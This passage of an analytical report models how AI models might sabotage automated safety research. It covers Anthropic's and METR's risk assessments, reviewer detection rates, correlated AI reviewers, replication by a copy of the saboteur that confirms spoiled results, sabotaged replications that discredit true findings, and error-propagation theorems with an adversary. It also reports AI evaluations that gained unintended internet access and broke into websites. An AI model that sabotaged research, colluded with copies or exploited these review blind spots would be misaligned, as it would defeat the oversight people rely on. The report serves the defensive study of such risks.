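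The company guards against targeted sabotage partly by trying not to depend heavily on any one result and by examining findings in more ways as it relies on them more. It also argues that catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because its staff would then search for the rest. This works only if the staff recognize that what they caught was deliberate. Let q be the share of caught sabotage that reviewers recognize as deliberate. In the example program, if d and q were both 50%, five acts would give a 76% chance of at least one recognition. If q were 2%, with d unchanged, the chance would be about 5%.

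A saboteur that spoils 2% of outputs at random falls between the diffuse and targeted pathways. Anthropic thinks diffuse sabotage would have to be more frequent than this to cause a catastrophe, and random sabotage doesn't target the most important results. Directing the same 2% at decisive results would be much closer to the targeted pathway. The *Sabotage Risk Report* also considers a model that acts only in ways that go unnoticed for many months. Anthropic thinks a current model is very unlikely to develop such a strategy without earlier failures revealing it.

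METR reviewed the February findings with access to the unredacted *Sabotage Risk Report* and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It agreed with the overall rating. But the judgment about diffuse sabotage depends on Anthropic's assessment of the model's goals, and METR didn't consider that assessment sensitive enough. METR expected models to recognize that many of the scenarios were artificial, and it knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. It was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. It also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

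One of METR's smaller objections is that Anthropic never said how often a model would have to misbehave before the company treated the misbehavior as evidence of dangerous goals. This is especially relevant to estimating s, because without such a figure outsiders can't compare "very low" with UK AISI's ceiling of about 1%, or tell what observation would change the rating.

METR disagreed more strongly with the evidence in another part of the Risk Report, on whether AI could automate research and development, a risk Anthropic had rated "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR would probably have rejected that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

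### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi explains that the company's individual claims still added up to a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The change was therefore not a response to confirmed sabotage of safety research.

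Part of the uncertainty is about what the newest models can do. The August report describes an internal system, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's released models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detect improvements.

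The scope of the rating changed as well. The February report included an AI that altered the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". The August wording quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* drops that phrase, and thezvi reports that the threat model now excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The August rating therefore leaves out harm from e, which the February rating covered along with harm from s. The August version also replaces "catastrophic" with "significantly harmful" in describing outcomes, so the two ratings aren't strictly comparable.

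Anthropic still argues that deliberate underperformance would probably be discovered. thezvi accepts this for conscious sabotage, at least over time, but not for poor work caused by a lack of motivation. The blogger also doubts how much Anthropic notices in general. In one set of evaluations, AI systems had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI, though those acts were more conspicuous than a false research result. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could have asked for an external review of the August report but did not.

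### The inputs compared

The ranges below come from the tests and audits, because the ratings don't give numbers the model can use. The model's results for delegation differ greatly between the low and high ends of these ranges, especially for e and d.

| Input | Example program | Evidence | Source | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rate, s | 2% | None found; ceiling about 1% with 297 independent trials, 2% if graders miss half, and higher if models recognize the test | UK AISI | Moderately for the tested models in similar scenarios; little for real work or new models |
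| Continuation of existing sabotage | Not included | 0–7%, depending on the model | UK AISI | As a comparison between models, not as a value of s |
| Honest error rate, e | 10% | 5–77% of papers, depending on the agent | Zhang and colleagues | Well enough to show that errors are common; less for the exact rate, given small samples, older models and a count per paper |
| Detection rate for sabotage, d | 50% | People little better than chance; the best models possibly better | Shenoy and colleagues | As a warning that 50% may be too high; one study, which doesn't measure routine review |
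| False-alarm rate, f | 10% | No measurement of a company's routine review | Assumption | Only as an illustration |

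## How review and replication absorb false results

In the example program, reviewers reject half of the wrong outputs they see. The best evidence on how realistic this assumption is comes from medical journals that have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many their reviewers reported.

### Planted errors

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), researchers took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, put eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that number significantly.

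*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers along the way helped only slightly. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, reached a similar conclusion about training from ten studies.

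Choosing more senior reviewers may not help either. In an analysis of 2,856 reviews for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, experience, academic rank and formal training in statistics did not significantly predict better reviews, according to KevinMD (2013), a blog for physicians. The blog also cites a 1998 test, in which the same journal sent 203 reviewers a fictitious manuscript full of errors, as evidence that reviews are often far from thorough.

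Two errors out of eight is 25%, and the BMJ averages are 29%, 30% and 33%. If review caught 30% of wrong results, about 83 would pass in the example program instead of 59, and they would make up 9.4% of accepted results instead of 6.9%.

These percentages give the chance that one reviewer reports one particular error, whereas d is the chance that checking rejects the whole output. A reviewer can miss the planted error and reject the paper for another reason, or report the error and still recommend acceptance. Journal reviewers also work mostly from the manuscript, while a company's reviewers can open the code and data.

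Detection rates also differed widely between errors. Reviewers at the BMJ most often noticed bias in how patients were assigned to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Schroter and colleagues warned that reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context, the kind of gap a saboteur would exploit.

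### AI reviewers

An automated program would probably leave much of its review to AI, because AI produces results faster than people can read them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of agents to work on optimization theory and physical science, with a fresh agent reviewing each result. They estimate that a full review by people would take months, and they have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked so far. That is encouraging, but a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof) had verified several of the results, and few experiments on a model's behavior can be checked that way.

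AI reviewers did much worse when researchers set out to fool them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers, so the detection rate was as low as 18%. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still scored the paper high enough for acceptance.

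AI reviewers can give a paper a higher score for a change of style alone. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite papers without adding any science, and AI reviewers then scored them 0.45 points higher on average. The AI reviewers were already lenient, giving average scores of 7.3 (GPT-5.1) and 6.1 (Claude), compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. However, the paper also reports a survey at the AAAI 2026 conference, which supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. Participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own.

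The material a reviewer sees may matter more than whether the reviewer is a person or an AI. In another study that Liu and colleagues describe, an auditor looked for hidden faults in AI research, such as a result selected after the fact from many attempts. Its accuracy was 53.7% with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the records of how the AI had done the work. If half the test cases were faulty (an assumption), and the auditor rejected 10% of the sound ones, it would have caught about 17% of the faulty cases with the manuscript alone and 73% with the records. Most of the public systems that Ding and colleagues examined don't release such records, so a company that keeps complete records has a large advantage over an outside reader.

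### Adding more reviewers

Suppose k reviewers check an output separately, each with detection rate d, and a single objection is enough to reject it. A flaw gets through only if all of them miss it. If they miss flaws independently of one another, this happens with probability (1 − d)^k, so the combined detection rate is

1 − (1 − d)^k

If each reviewer has a d = 30% chance of catching a given flaw, two reviewers catch 51% of flaws and nine catch 96%. Adding reviewers can easily make up for weak ones, but this depends heavily on the reviewers being independent.

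Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested independence with nine language models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. From the average correlation φ between the errors of two models, he calculated an effective number of votes:

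k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the result is 2.18. If φ stayed the same, adding models could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same developer, and asking the models to reason step by step slightly strengthened the correlation.

Other panels show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI to label products for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6. (That panel still did better than any of its members alone, whereas Kohli's did no better than its best member.)

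Kohli measured how much information a panel's combined votes contain, on tasks that didn't involve finding flaws in research. That doesn't establish that nine AI reviewers would catch 51% of flaws, as two independent ones would. When one objection is enough, the share of flaws caught depends on how often all the reviewers miss the same flaw, which average correlation doesn't determine.

Two simple models show how much difference this makes. In the *blind-spot* model, a share b of flaws is invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer catches any other flaw with probability h, independently of the rest. The combined detection rate is then

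(1 − b)[1 − (1 − h)^k]

For a single reviewer this must equal d, so (1 − b)h = d. The correlation between two reviewers is φ = (h − d)/(1 − d). With d = 30% and φ = 0.39, h is about 57% and b about 48%. In the *gradual* model, flaws range continuously from easy to hard, and the chance of catching a flaw follows a beta distribution with the same d and φ.

| Reviewers | Flaws caught, independent | Flaws caught, gradual | Flaws caught, blind spots | Sound outputs rejected, independent |
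|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 43% | 19% |
| 3 | 66% | 50% | 48% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 59% | 52% | 41% |
| 9 | 96% | 68% | 52% | 61% |

The gradual model fits Kohli's data better. Given the 32% average error rate of Kohli's nine models, it predicts that all nine would be right on 29% of the items and all wrong on 4.8%. Kohli observed 29% and 5.1%. The blind-spot model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 16%. For honest mistakes, 68% is therefore the better guess for nine reviewers, if research review resembles Kohli's task at all.

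Sabotage differs from honest mistakes because the AI can choose flaws that are hard to catch. Suppose the nine reviewers caught 68% of the honest mistakes in the example program but none of the sabotage. About 31 mistakes and all 20 sabotaged outputs would pass, so sabotage would account for 39% of the surviving flaws despite being 2% of the work.

The last column of the table shows the share of sound outputs that would be rejected if the program acted on every objection and reviewers' false alarms were independent. With nine reviewers who each reject 10% of sound outputs, that share is 61%. Requiring a majority would prevent this, but when each reviewer has only a 30% chance of seeing a flaw, at least five of nine independent reviewers would see it only about 10% of the time. A better solution is to make reviewers point to the specific flaw, so that somebody can check the objection before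 rejecting the output.

The table also suggests that adding a different kind of reviewer helps more than adding another similar one. In the gradual model, adding one fully independent reviewer, also with d = 30%, to three AI reviewers would raise the share of flaws caught from 50% to 65%. Achieving the same increase with AI reviewers alone would take several more of them.

### How replication settles a claim

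Once a false result has passed review, the next chance to catch it comes when someone repeats the experiment or tests the same claim in another way. The model by Nissen and colleagues, in which each published result raises or lowers belief in a claim, shows how many such tests it takes to settle the claim.

A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α and a negative result by β/(1 − α), where 1 − β is the power of the test and α its false-positive rate. With a power of 80% and α = 5%, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and a negative one divides them by 4.75. Suppose researchers start at even odds and accept a claim once they are more than 99.9% sure of it. They would then accept it after three positive results in a row and reject it after five negative ones in a row.

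In the model, true claims almost always end up accepted. At these error rates, many false claims do too if researchers publish fewer than about 20–30% of their negative results. The share can be lower in medicine. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials in which negative studies were published as negative results little more than a tenth as often as positive studies were published as positive.

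When publications on average raise belief in a false claim, requiring more evidence only makes it more certain that the claim will be accepted. It helps more if negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance, which can happen because a failure to confirm an accepted claim is surprising. A company could go further and circulate every internal result, positive or negative.

McElreath and Smaldino look at many claims at once and give each a tally equal to its published positive results minus its negative ones. Replication gradually moves true claims toward high tallies and false claims toward low ones. How quickly a tally becomes trustworthy depends mainly on the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of new hypotheses that are true.

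In one of their examples, only one new hypothesis in 1,000 is true, and power and α are again 80% and 5%, so each positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16. As a rough estimate, a claim is 1.6% likely to be true after one positive result, 20% after two, and 80% after three. In the full model, claims with a tally of three or more are true over 80% of the time. With weaker tests and more false positives, a claim from a field with a low base rate needs a tally of five or more to be more likely true than false.

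More replication has surprisingly little effect on how far a given tally can be trusted. It mainly brings more claims to high tallies. Replications with a power of only 50% still separate true claims from false ones, but they leave many true claims with negative tallies. A single failure is therefore weak grounds for abandoning a claim, even though McElreath and Smaldino find that a failed replication is typically more informative than a successful one.

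### Replication rates in practice

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and reported in 2015 that 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 studies in experimental economics and reported in 2016 that they had replicated 11 (61%). If the repeats had an 80% chance of confirming a true finding and a 5% chance of confirming a false one, about 41% of the psychology findings and 75% of the economics findings would have been true.

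Replication in the example program should succeed more often, since 93% of its accepted results are right. Suppose the company has someone replicate every accepted result, and this person makes mistakes 10% of the time, independently of the original work, with each mistake reversing the verdict. The replications would confirm about 715 of the 794 sound results and six of the 59 wrong ones. Only 0.8% of the confirmed results would be wrong, down from 6.9% before replication, but the company would have to repeat a whole year's work. Replicating a random tenth of the results would expose only about five of the 59 wrong ones.

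The company could learn almost nothing about sabotage from the replication rate. About 84.5% of replications would succeed with the sabotage and 85.4% without it. The company would need several thousand replications to distinguish these rates reliably, and the program has far fewer results than that. It couldn't identify the sabotage from the failures either, because 79 of the roughly 132 results that failed to replicate would be sound and only nine would be sabotaged.

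### When the replicator is a copy

These figures assume that the replicator's mistakes are unrelated to the original researcher's. An AI company may well use the same model for both jobs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If a replicator makes mistakes at rate e, the chance that it repeats a mistake in the original is

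e + φ(1 − e)

The chance that a replicator repeats a mistake is 10% if its errors are independent, 32% if it is a different model (error correlation φ = 0.24) and 45% if it is a near-copy (φ = 0.39). An exact copy would probably repeat mistakes even more often, because the two near-copies were trained separately. The correlations come from judging tasks, so they are only a rough guide to research.

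A copy of a saboteur could also recognize the spoiled results and confirm them on purpose. For the table below, we assume that the copy confirms every spoiled result and that other replicators confirm a tenth of them.

| Replicator | Mistakes confirmed (of 49) | Sabotage confirmed (of 10) | Wrong share of confirmed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Different model | 15 | 1 | 2.2% |
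| Copy of the saboteur | 22 | 10 | 4.1% |

Replication by a copy still removes more than half of the honest mistakes, so the company would see it working. But all the sabotaged results would survive, and each would now have a successful replication supporting it.

In the Nissen model, a false claim that starts at even odds becomes established after three positive results if nobody else tests it. If review rejects half of the AI's 20 sabotaged outputs, about ten are accepted, which is enough to establish three false claims. If those claims were among the 12 decisive results, a 2% sabotage rate would have settled a quarter of them.

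Honest tests make it much harder for a saboteur to get a false claim accepted. With 80% power, α = 5% and every result published, belief in a false claim rises on average only if more than 36% of its tests come out positive, so a saboteur whose tests always support the claim would have to run about a third of them. A smaller share could still do harm in the McElreath and Smaldino model. If a fifth of the tests of false claims were rigged to come out positive, α would rise from 5% to about 24%. A hypothesis that started with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being true would then be only about 4% likely to be true after three positive results, but readers who didn't know about the rigging would still believe it was 80% likely, as it would be without rigging.

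### Making a true finding fail

A saboteur might attack true findings instead. Suppose a team discovers that a new model deceives its users, and the AI assigned to replicate the finding deliberately runs a test too weak to detect the deception. The team could attribute the original result to chance and drop it.

Discrediting a true claim over a series of tests is harder than sustaining belief in a false one. In the Nissen model, an honest success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, while a sabotaged failure divides them by only 4.75. The saboteur would have to run about 55% of the tests before belief in a true claim began to fall on average.

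Many teams will replicate a result only once, though, so a single sabotaged failure may be decisive. A few such failures would also be hard to notice, because honest replicators in the example program already fail to confirm 79 sound results. A second replication by someone independent is a good defense, because only 1% of sound results would fail two honest attempts. The company could reserve second replications for findings that count against releasing a model, where a false failure does the most harm.

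### Research tuned to its reviewers

All these calculations treat d as fixed. It could fall over time if the AI learns what its reviewers like, even if it doesn't intend to deceive them.

Liu and colleagues model this as a game between authors and reviewers. Authors do either exploratory research or *acceptance-oriented* research, which they design around the expected response of reviewers. Reviewers either check claims carefully or rely on *proxy* signals, such as whether a paper looks complete. Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that rely on proxies. The extra reward for each shortcut depends on how common the other one is:

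authors' gain from acceptance-oriented research = g0 + g1·y

reviewers' gain from proxy review = r0 + r1·x

The constants g0 and r0 are negative, so neither shortcut is beneficial when the other is absent. The coefficient g1 is positive because proxy review makes acceptance-oriented papers more likely to succeed, and r1 is positive because a large number of low-effort papers leaves reviewers less time for each one. The gain from writing acceptance-oriented papers turns positive once y passes −g0/g1, and the gain from proxy review does so once x passes −r0/r1. For example, if g0 = −0.2, g1 = 0.5, r0 = −0.3 and r1 = 0.5, the thresholds are y = 40% and x = 60%.

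Below both thresholds, careful review and exploratory research reinforce each other until the shortcuts die out, while above both, the shortcuts take over. If only one threshold has been passed, the outcome depends on the starting point and on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. A research community can therefore get stuck in the bad state even though everyone would prefer the good one, because an author or reviewer who changes alone ends up worse off. Liu and colleagues find that partial reforms may fail for this reason, but a temporary push can have a lasting effect if it moves the community past the boundary between the two states.

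Their numerical examples are illustrations, not estimates, so we don't know how close a real program is to the boundary. As with the threshold curve in the damage count, the effect of sabotage depends on how close the program already is to the threshold. Sabotage of 2% of outputs could raise x by at most two percentage points. That would make no lasting difference to a program well inside the good region, but it could push one already at the edge across the boundary.

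A company can train an AI directly on reviewers' approval, so the AI may adapt to review much faster than human authors do. But unlike the scientific community, a company controls the rewards for both the AI and its reviewers. It can reward reviewers for finding flaws that later prove real, and train the AI on independently confirmed results instead of on acceptance. It can also occasionally plant errors, as the medical journals did, to check whether d has fallen.

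## How false results spread through work that relies on them

Reviewers in the example program accept 59 wrong results, and other researchers then build on them. A team can run an experiment correctly and still reach a false conclusion because it started from one of these results. A result is tainted if it is sabotaged or if it depends, directly or through other results, on a sabotaged one. The number of tainted results depends on how many sabotaged outputs pass review and on the shape of the dependency graph.

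### Three shapes of research agenda

If all the studies are separate, nothing spreads. The ten sabotaged outputs that pass review remain ten, or 1.2% of the 853 accepted results.

In a chain, each result builds on the one before it. A result that rests on ten accepted earlier ones is safe only if all ten are clean, so the chance that it rests on at least one sabotaged result is

1 − (1 − 0.0117)^10 ≈ 11%

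Honest mistakes spread in the same way as sabotage, so the last result in a chain of ten has a 51% chance of resting on at least one wrong result from either cause. If the program's accepted results formed about 85 such chains, sabotage would taint 6.2% of the results, about five times as many as if the studies were separate.

In the third shape, many studies share one tool, such as the program that searches a model's conversations for signs of deception. If 40% of outputs use the tool, sabotaging it once taints all of them.

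| Agenda | Tainted results expected if the AI sabotages at random | Most results that one spoiled output can taint |
|---|---|---|
| Separate studies | 10 | 1 |
| Chains of ten | 53 | 10 |
| One tool behind 40% of results | 14 | about 341 |

The average for the shared tool is low because an AI that picks its targets at random will probably miss the tool, so an accepted tool has only a 1.2% chance of being sabotaged. An AI that sabotaged the tool on purpose would use one of its 20 acts of sabotage, get the tool past review half the time, and taint an average of 171 results. If reviewers sent a rejected tool back to the same AI to fix, the AI could try again, and within three attempts it would have an 87.5% chance of getting a sabotaged tool accepted.

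On the other hand, a popular tool has many users who might notice a flaw. If each of the 341 results carried an independent 1% chance that its author would notice the flaw, the chance that at least one would notice is about 97%. This protection works well for a tool that crashes or gives absurd numbers, but badly for a deception detector that misses one kind of deception, because its users see the same clean result they would see if the model were honest.

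Taint also overstates the damage somewhat, because a study may cite an earlier result without needing it, or its conclusion may have other support. If relying on a false result made a study's own result false only half the time, the 11% figure for a result that rests directly on ten others would fall to about 6%.

### Cumulative knowledge as a random process

Real agendas mix these shapes, and people go on checking old results while they add new ones. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022), in *Is This Correct?*, model both activities together. One of their motivating cases is Alzheimer's research, where investigators found evidence in 2022 that some of the field's most influential papers may be fabricated. They call their model a cumulative knowledge process. It starts from one true result and then repeats four steps:

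1. A new result attaches to one existing result, its parent. It chooses among the results that people still accept, with probability proportional to one plus the number of accepted results already built directly on each. Popular results therefore attract more followers.
2. The new result's own derivation is wrong with probability ε. If the derivation is right but the parent is false, the new result is false too.
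3. With probability p, the new result triggers a check, which goes back from the new result to its parent, its grandparent and so on, for up to k steps.
4. If the check meets an error, or a result that people already know to be false, everything on the path between there and the new result is exposed. Nobody builds on exposed results any more.

After a check exposes an error, people may go on accepting other results that depend on it but were not on the path of the check. Those results are also false, and exposing them takes further checks.

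The attachment rule alone shows how much the timing of sabotage matters. Suppose that n results accumulate without any checks after acceptance. The expected number that rest on the i-th result, counting the result itself, is

½ × [1 + (2n − 1)/(2i − 1)]

If one of the example program's 853 accepted results were spoiled, it would taint about 45 results if it were the tenth, about five if it were the hundredth, and hardly any besides itself if it were the 800th. An AI that sabotages at an even rate all year therefore does most of its indirect damage in the first few weeks. Averaged over all positions, a spoiled result taints about 4.9 results, so ten surviving acts of sabotage would taint somewhat fewer than 49, because some would taint the same results.

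### When errors die out and when they survive

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues first analyze a simple version, in which the starting result is false and every later derivation is right. Everything built on the starting result is then false by inheritance, and the question is whether checks will eventually expose it all. They prove three things about this version:

- If p is at least 6/7 and k is at least 5, the error dies out with certainty.
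- If p is at most 1/4, the error can survive forever, however deep the checks go.
- If k is 2, the error can survive forever at any p below 1.

"Can survive" means that the probability of survival is greater than zero. It doesn't mean that survival is likely.

The last finding is surprising because it holds even if 99% of new results trigger a check. Suppose a false result has one follow-up, A, and A has one follow-up, B, on which everyone else builds. A check two steps long reaches the false result only if it starts from a new result built directly on A. As the literature below B grows, new results become less likely to build directly on A. The chance that the t-th new result is the first to do so falls roughly as 1/t², so the average waiting time is infinite. By the time a check exposes A, the literature below it contains many other places with the same structure, and each can restart the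 process.

Ordinary review examines an output and perhaps the results it cites directly, so k is 1 or less. Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* that, in the simple version, if errors are eliminated at one level of checking, they are also eliminated when checks are deeper or more frequent. Errors that can survive two-step checks can therefore also survive one-step checks. In this model, a company that reviews every new output but never looks further back may never get rid of an old error.

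Tracing errors further back can't make up for checking too few new results. Checking 6/7 of new results five steps back eliminates the error and examines an average of about 4.3 earlier results per new result. If only a quarter are checked, but 20 steps back, the average rises to about five, yet the error can survive.

Nobody has proved what happens when p is between 1/4 and 6/7 and the checks are deeper than two steps, or when k is 3 or 4 and p is high. Brandenberger and colleagues conjecture that a single boundary separates elimination from survival, and their simulations of 2,000 steps give an idea of where it lies. A rate of 6/7 is therefore known to be sufficient, but a much lower rate might also work.

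### Why the proof works

The proof of elimination assigns a score to the false results that people still accept and shows that the score tends to fall. These results form families, each of which has a top, the oldest accepted false result in it. For a result v, let |v| be the number of steps from v back to the top of its family, and let d(v) be one plus the number of accepted results built directly on v. The family's score is

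Φ = Σ d(v) × 2^|v|

Results deep in the family matter more because checks take longer to reach them. Let D be the sum of d(v) over the family, so that a new result in the family has v as its parent with probability d(v)/D.

If no check succeeds, the newcomer adds 2^|v| to the score by giving its parent another follower and 2^(|v| + 1) by being there itself, for a total of 3 × 2^|v|. The average over the possible parents is 3Φ/D.

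If a check reaches past the top of the family, the top result is exposed and every remaining result moves at least one step closer to the surface, so the score falls by at least half. In a family of k or more results, the new result lands close enough to the top for a check to reach past it with probability at least (2k − 3)/D, and it triggers a check with probability p. The average loss is therefore at least ½p(2k − 3)Φ/D.

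The loss outweighs the gain when

p(2k − 3) ≥ 6

At k = 5 this gives p ≥ 6/7. At k = 4, p would have to be 6/5, which is impossible, so the argument fails, though errors might still die out. An earlier version of the paper gave the required depth as 4, and a correction raised it to 5. In families of fewer than k results, every check reaches the top, and a similar calculation requires p ≥ 6/7.

The score can't become negative, tends to fall, and changes by at least one at every step. It can therefore settle only at zero, where no accepted false results remain.

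The proof of survival uses a different score, which counts families and tips (accepted false results that nobody has built on yet). More than half the time, a new result builds on something other than a tip and so adds a tip. A check lowers the score by at most two points. The score therefore rises by more than ½ − 2p on average, which is positive when p is below 1/4.

### New errors and the share that goes undetected

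In the full model, new errors keep arriving at rate ε. The condition that Ben-Eliezer and colleagues derive for elimination becomes, for any k of 5 or more,

(1 − ε)(3 − 3.5p) + 2ε(1 − p) < 0

which is the same as

p > (6 − 2ε)/(7 − 3ε)

In the example program, 2% of outputs are sabotaged and 9.8% are mistaken, so ε is 11.8% and p must exceed 86.7%. That is only one percentage point above the 6/7 required in the simple version. The required rate of checking is high, but it depends little on the error rate, at least while errors are a minority.

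When the condition holds, the number of undetected false results also has a limit:

expected false results still accepted < ε(1 − p)/(1 − ε) × expected true results

With ε at 11.8% and p at 87%, there would be fewer than 18 undetected false results for every 1,000 true ones. The right-hand side is the number of false results there would be if errors got in whenever their first check didn't happen, but never spread. Frequent, deep checks thus remove inherited errors about as fast as they arise. The limit holds at every moment, whereas elimination only describes what happens eventually.

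Better checking strategies could not lower this limit by much. In this model, a result is re-examined only when someone builds on it, and some errors are always too recent for anyone to have done so.

### Several parents and an adversary

A tree in which every result has one parent models research poorly, because an experiment may use a dataset, two tools and an earlier finding. Brandenberger and colleagues let each result have several parents and allow many attachment rules, including one in which new results attach to accepted results chosen at random. In their model, checks still eliminate errors if they are frequent and deep enough.

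Several parents can even make checking easier, because a result with several parents may have a short route back to an error. In the simple version with one parent, checks of two steps are never enough. With at least three parents per result and a separate check through each of them, Brandenberger and colleagues find that two steps can be enough if p is high. (The figure might really be three, since their calculation predates the correction that raised the single-parent depth.)

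One of the attachment rules they exclude matters for shared tools. If a result's attraction grows with the cube of its number of followers, errors can survive at any checking rate below 100% and any fixed checking depth k, because a single result can become so dominant that everyone builds on it from then on. If the error lies more than k steps behind that result, no check reaches it. This could happen with a deception detector that everyone uses if its flaw came from a training dataset several steps earlier, since users might all check the detector without checking the dataset.

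They also add an adversary, who controls a share q of the steps. In those steps the adversary decides whether the new result is wrong and which existing results it builds on, up to a maximum of r, and no check takes place. For the popularity rule with deep checks, their condition for elimination is

(1 − q)[(1 − ε)(3 − 3.5p) + 2ε(1 − p)] + q(r + 2) ≤ 0

Taking q as the example program's 2% sabotage rate and ε as its 10% honest error rate gives the following requirements:

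| Earlier results that a sabotaged output can build on (r) | Checking rate that guarantees elimination |
|---|---|
| No sabotage | 86.6% |
| 1 | 88.4% |
| 10 | 93.9% |
| More than 20 | None |

A saboteur that controls 2% of the steps therefore makes little difference if it can attach each output to only one earlier result, but a large difference if it can attach each output to many. In the case shown in the last row, the theorem doesn't guarantee that errors die out, though they still might. The limit on undetected false results applies only when there is no adversary. Under sabotage, the theory can therefore guarantee that false results will eventually disappear, but it doesn't limit how many there will be in the meantime.

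Checks in this version can also miss errors. If a check recognizes an error with probability c, independently each time, all the conditions for elimination hold with p × c in place of p. For example, checking every output with reviewers who catch half the flaws is equivalent to checking half the outputs with perfect reviewers. The example program's 50% detection rate therefore counts as a checking probability of at most 50%, even if its reviewers also look five steps back. This is well below 86.7% but above the 16% below which Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that errors can survive at this error rate, so the outcome for the example program is unknown.

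Single reviewers at medical journals caught about 30% of planted errors, and nine AI reviewers with partly shared blind spots were estimated to catch 68%. Both rates fall short of 86.7%, even if the company checks everything. Shared blind spots also do more harm here than in a single round of review. In the model, each new check has a fresh chance of catching an old error, but if no reviewer can see the flaw, c is zero and later checks don't help.

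Under any attachment rule, errors can survive whenever p is below ε. This follows from counting the places where a stretch of undetected false work begins. A new error that escapes its check adds one such place, which happens with probability ε(1 − p). A check triggered by a correctly derived result removes at most one, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)p. The difference is ε − p, so the count tends to grow when p is smaller than ε. (If a separate check runs through each parent, the average number of checks per result replaces p.) With the example's error rates, errors could survive in a program that started checks from fewer than 11.8% of its new outputs.

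### How far the theorems apply to a company

These theorems describe what happens in the long run, but an AI company makes its decision after a fixed time. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show, for example, that even when errors survive, deep checks keep each connected family of false results small compared with the whole literature. After t results, the largest family is unlikely to exceed a constant times t^0.55. But the constant in the proof grows very fast with the depth of the checks. The shallowest checks that their detailed proof covers start from about a sixth of new results and go back 38 steps. For these checks, the limit is larger than the entire literature until t reaches about 10^17, so it gives no information about a program with 853 accepted results.

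Another assumption is that a check never rejects a sound derivation, though it may accept many false ones. Reviewers in the example program, however, reject 10% of sound outputs. A check that goes back five steps examines six outputs, including the new one. If all six were sound and each had an independent 10% chance of being rejected, the check would wrongly reject at least one 47% of the time, and it would then discard everything on the path from that output to the new result. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the figure would be 6%. Deep checks are therefore practical only if somebody confirms a supposed error before the company withdraws the work that relies on it.

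Deep checks also take effort. If 87% of new results each trigger a check of up to six outputs, that means as many as 5.2 examinations per output, or about 5,200 a year in the example program. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note that this effort per output stays the same however large the literature becomes, which is an advantage over checking all of a result's ancestors. Many of the examinations would cover the same popular results again, and a company could skip some of those if it trusted the earlier checks. But in the model, the repeated examinations eventually expose errors that earlier checks missed.

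The most serious mismatch between the model and an automated program is in who does the checking. In the model, whoever produces a new result decides whether to check what it relies on, and the thresholds require that more than six in seven do so honestly and effectively. That is plausible for a scientific community in which most people have no reason to protect a particular error. In an automated program, a single AI model may write most of the outputs. It could check honestly when an error is an ordinary mistake and report nothing when the error is its own sabotage. The company would see frequent checks and many corrections, but only checks by people and other AI models would count toward p for sabotage. If they checked 30% of outputs, p would be at most 30%.

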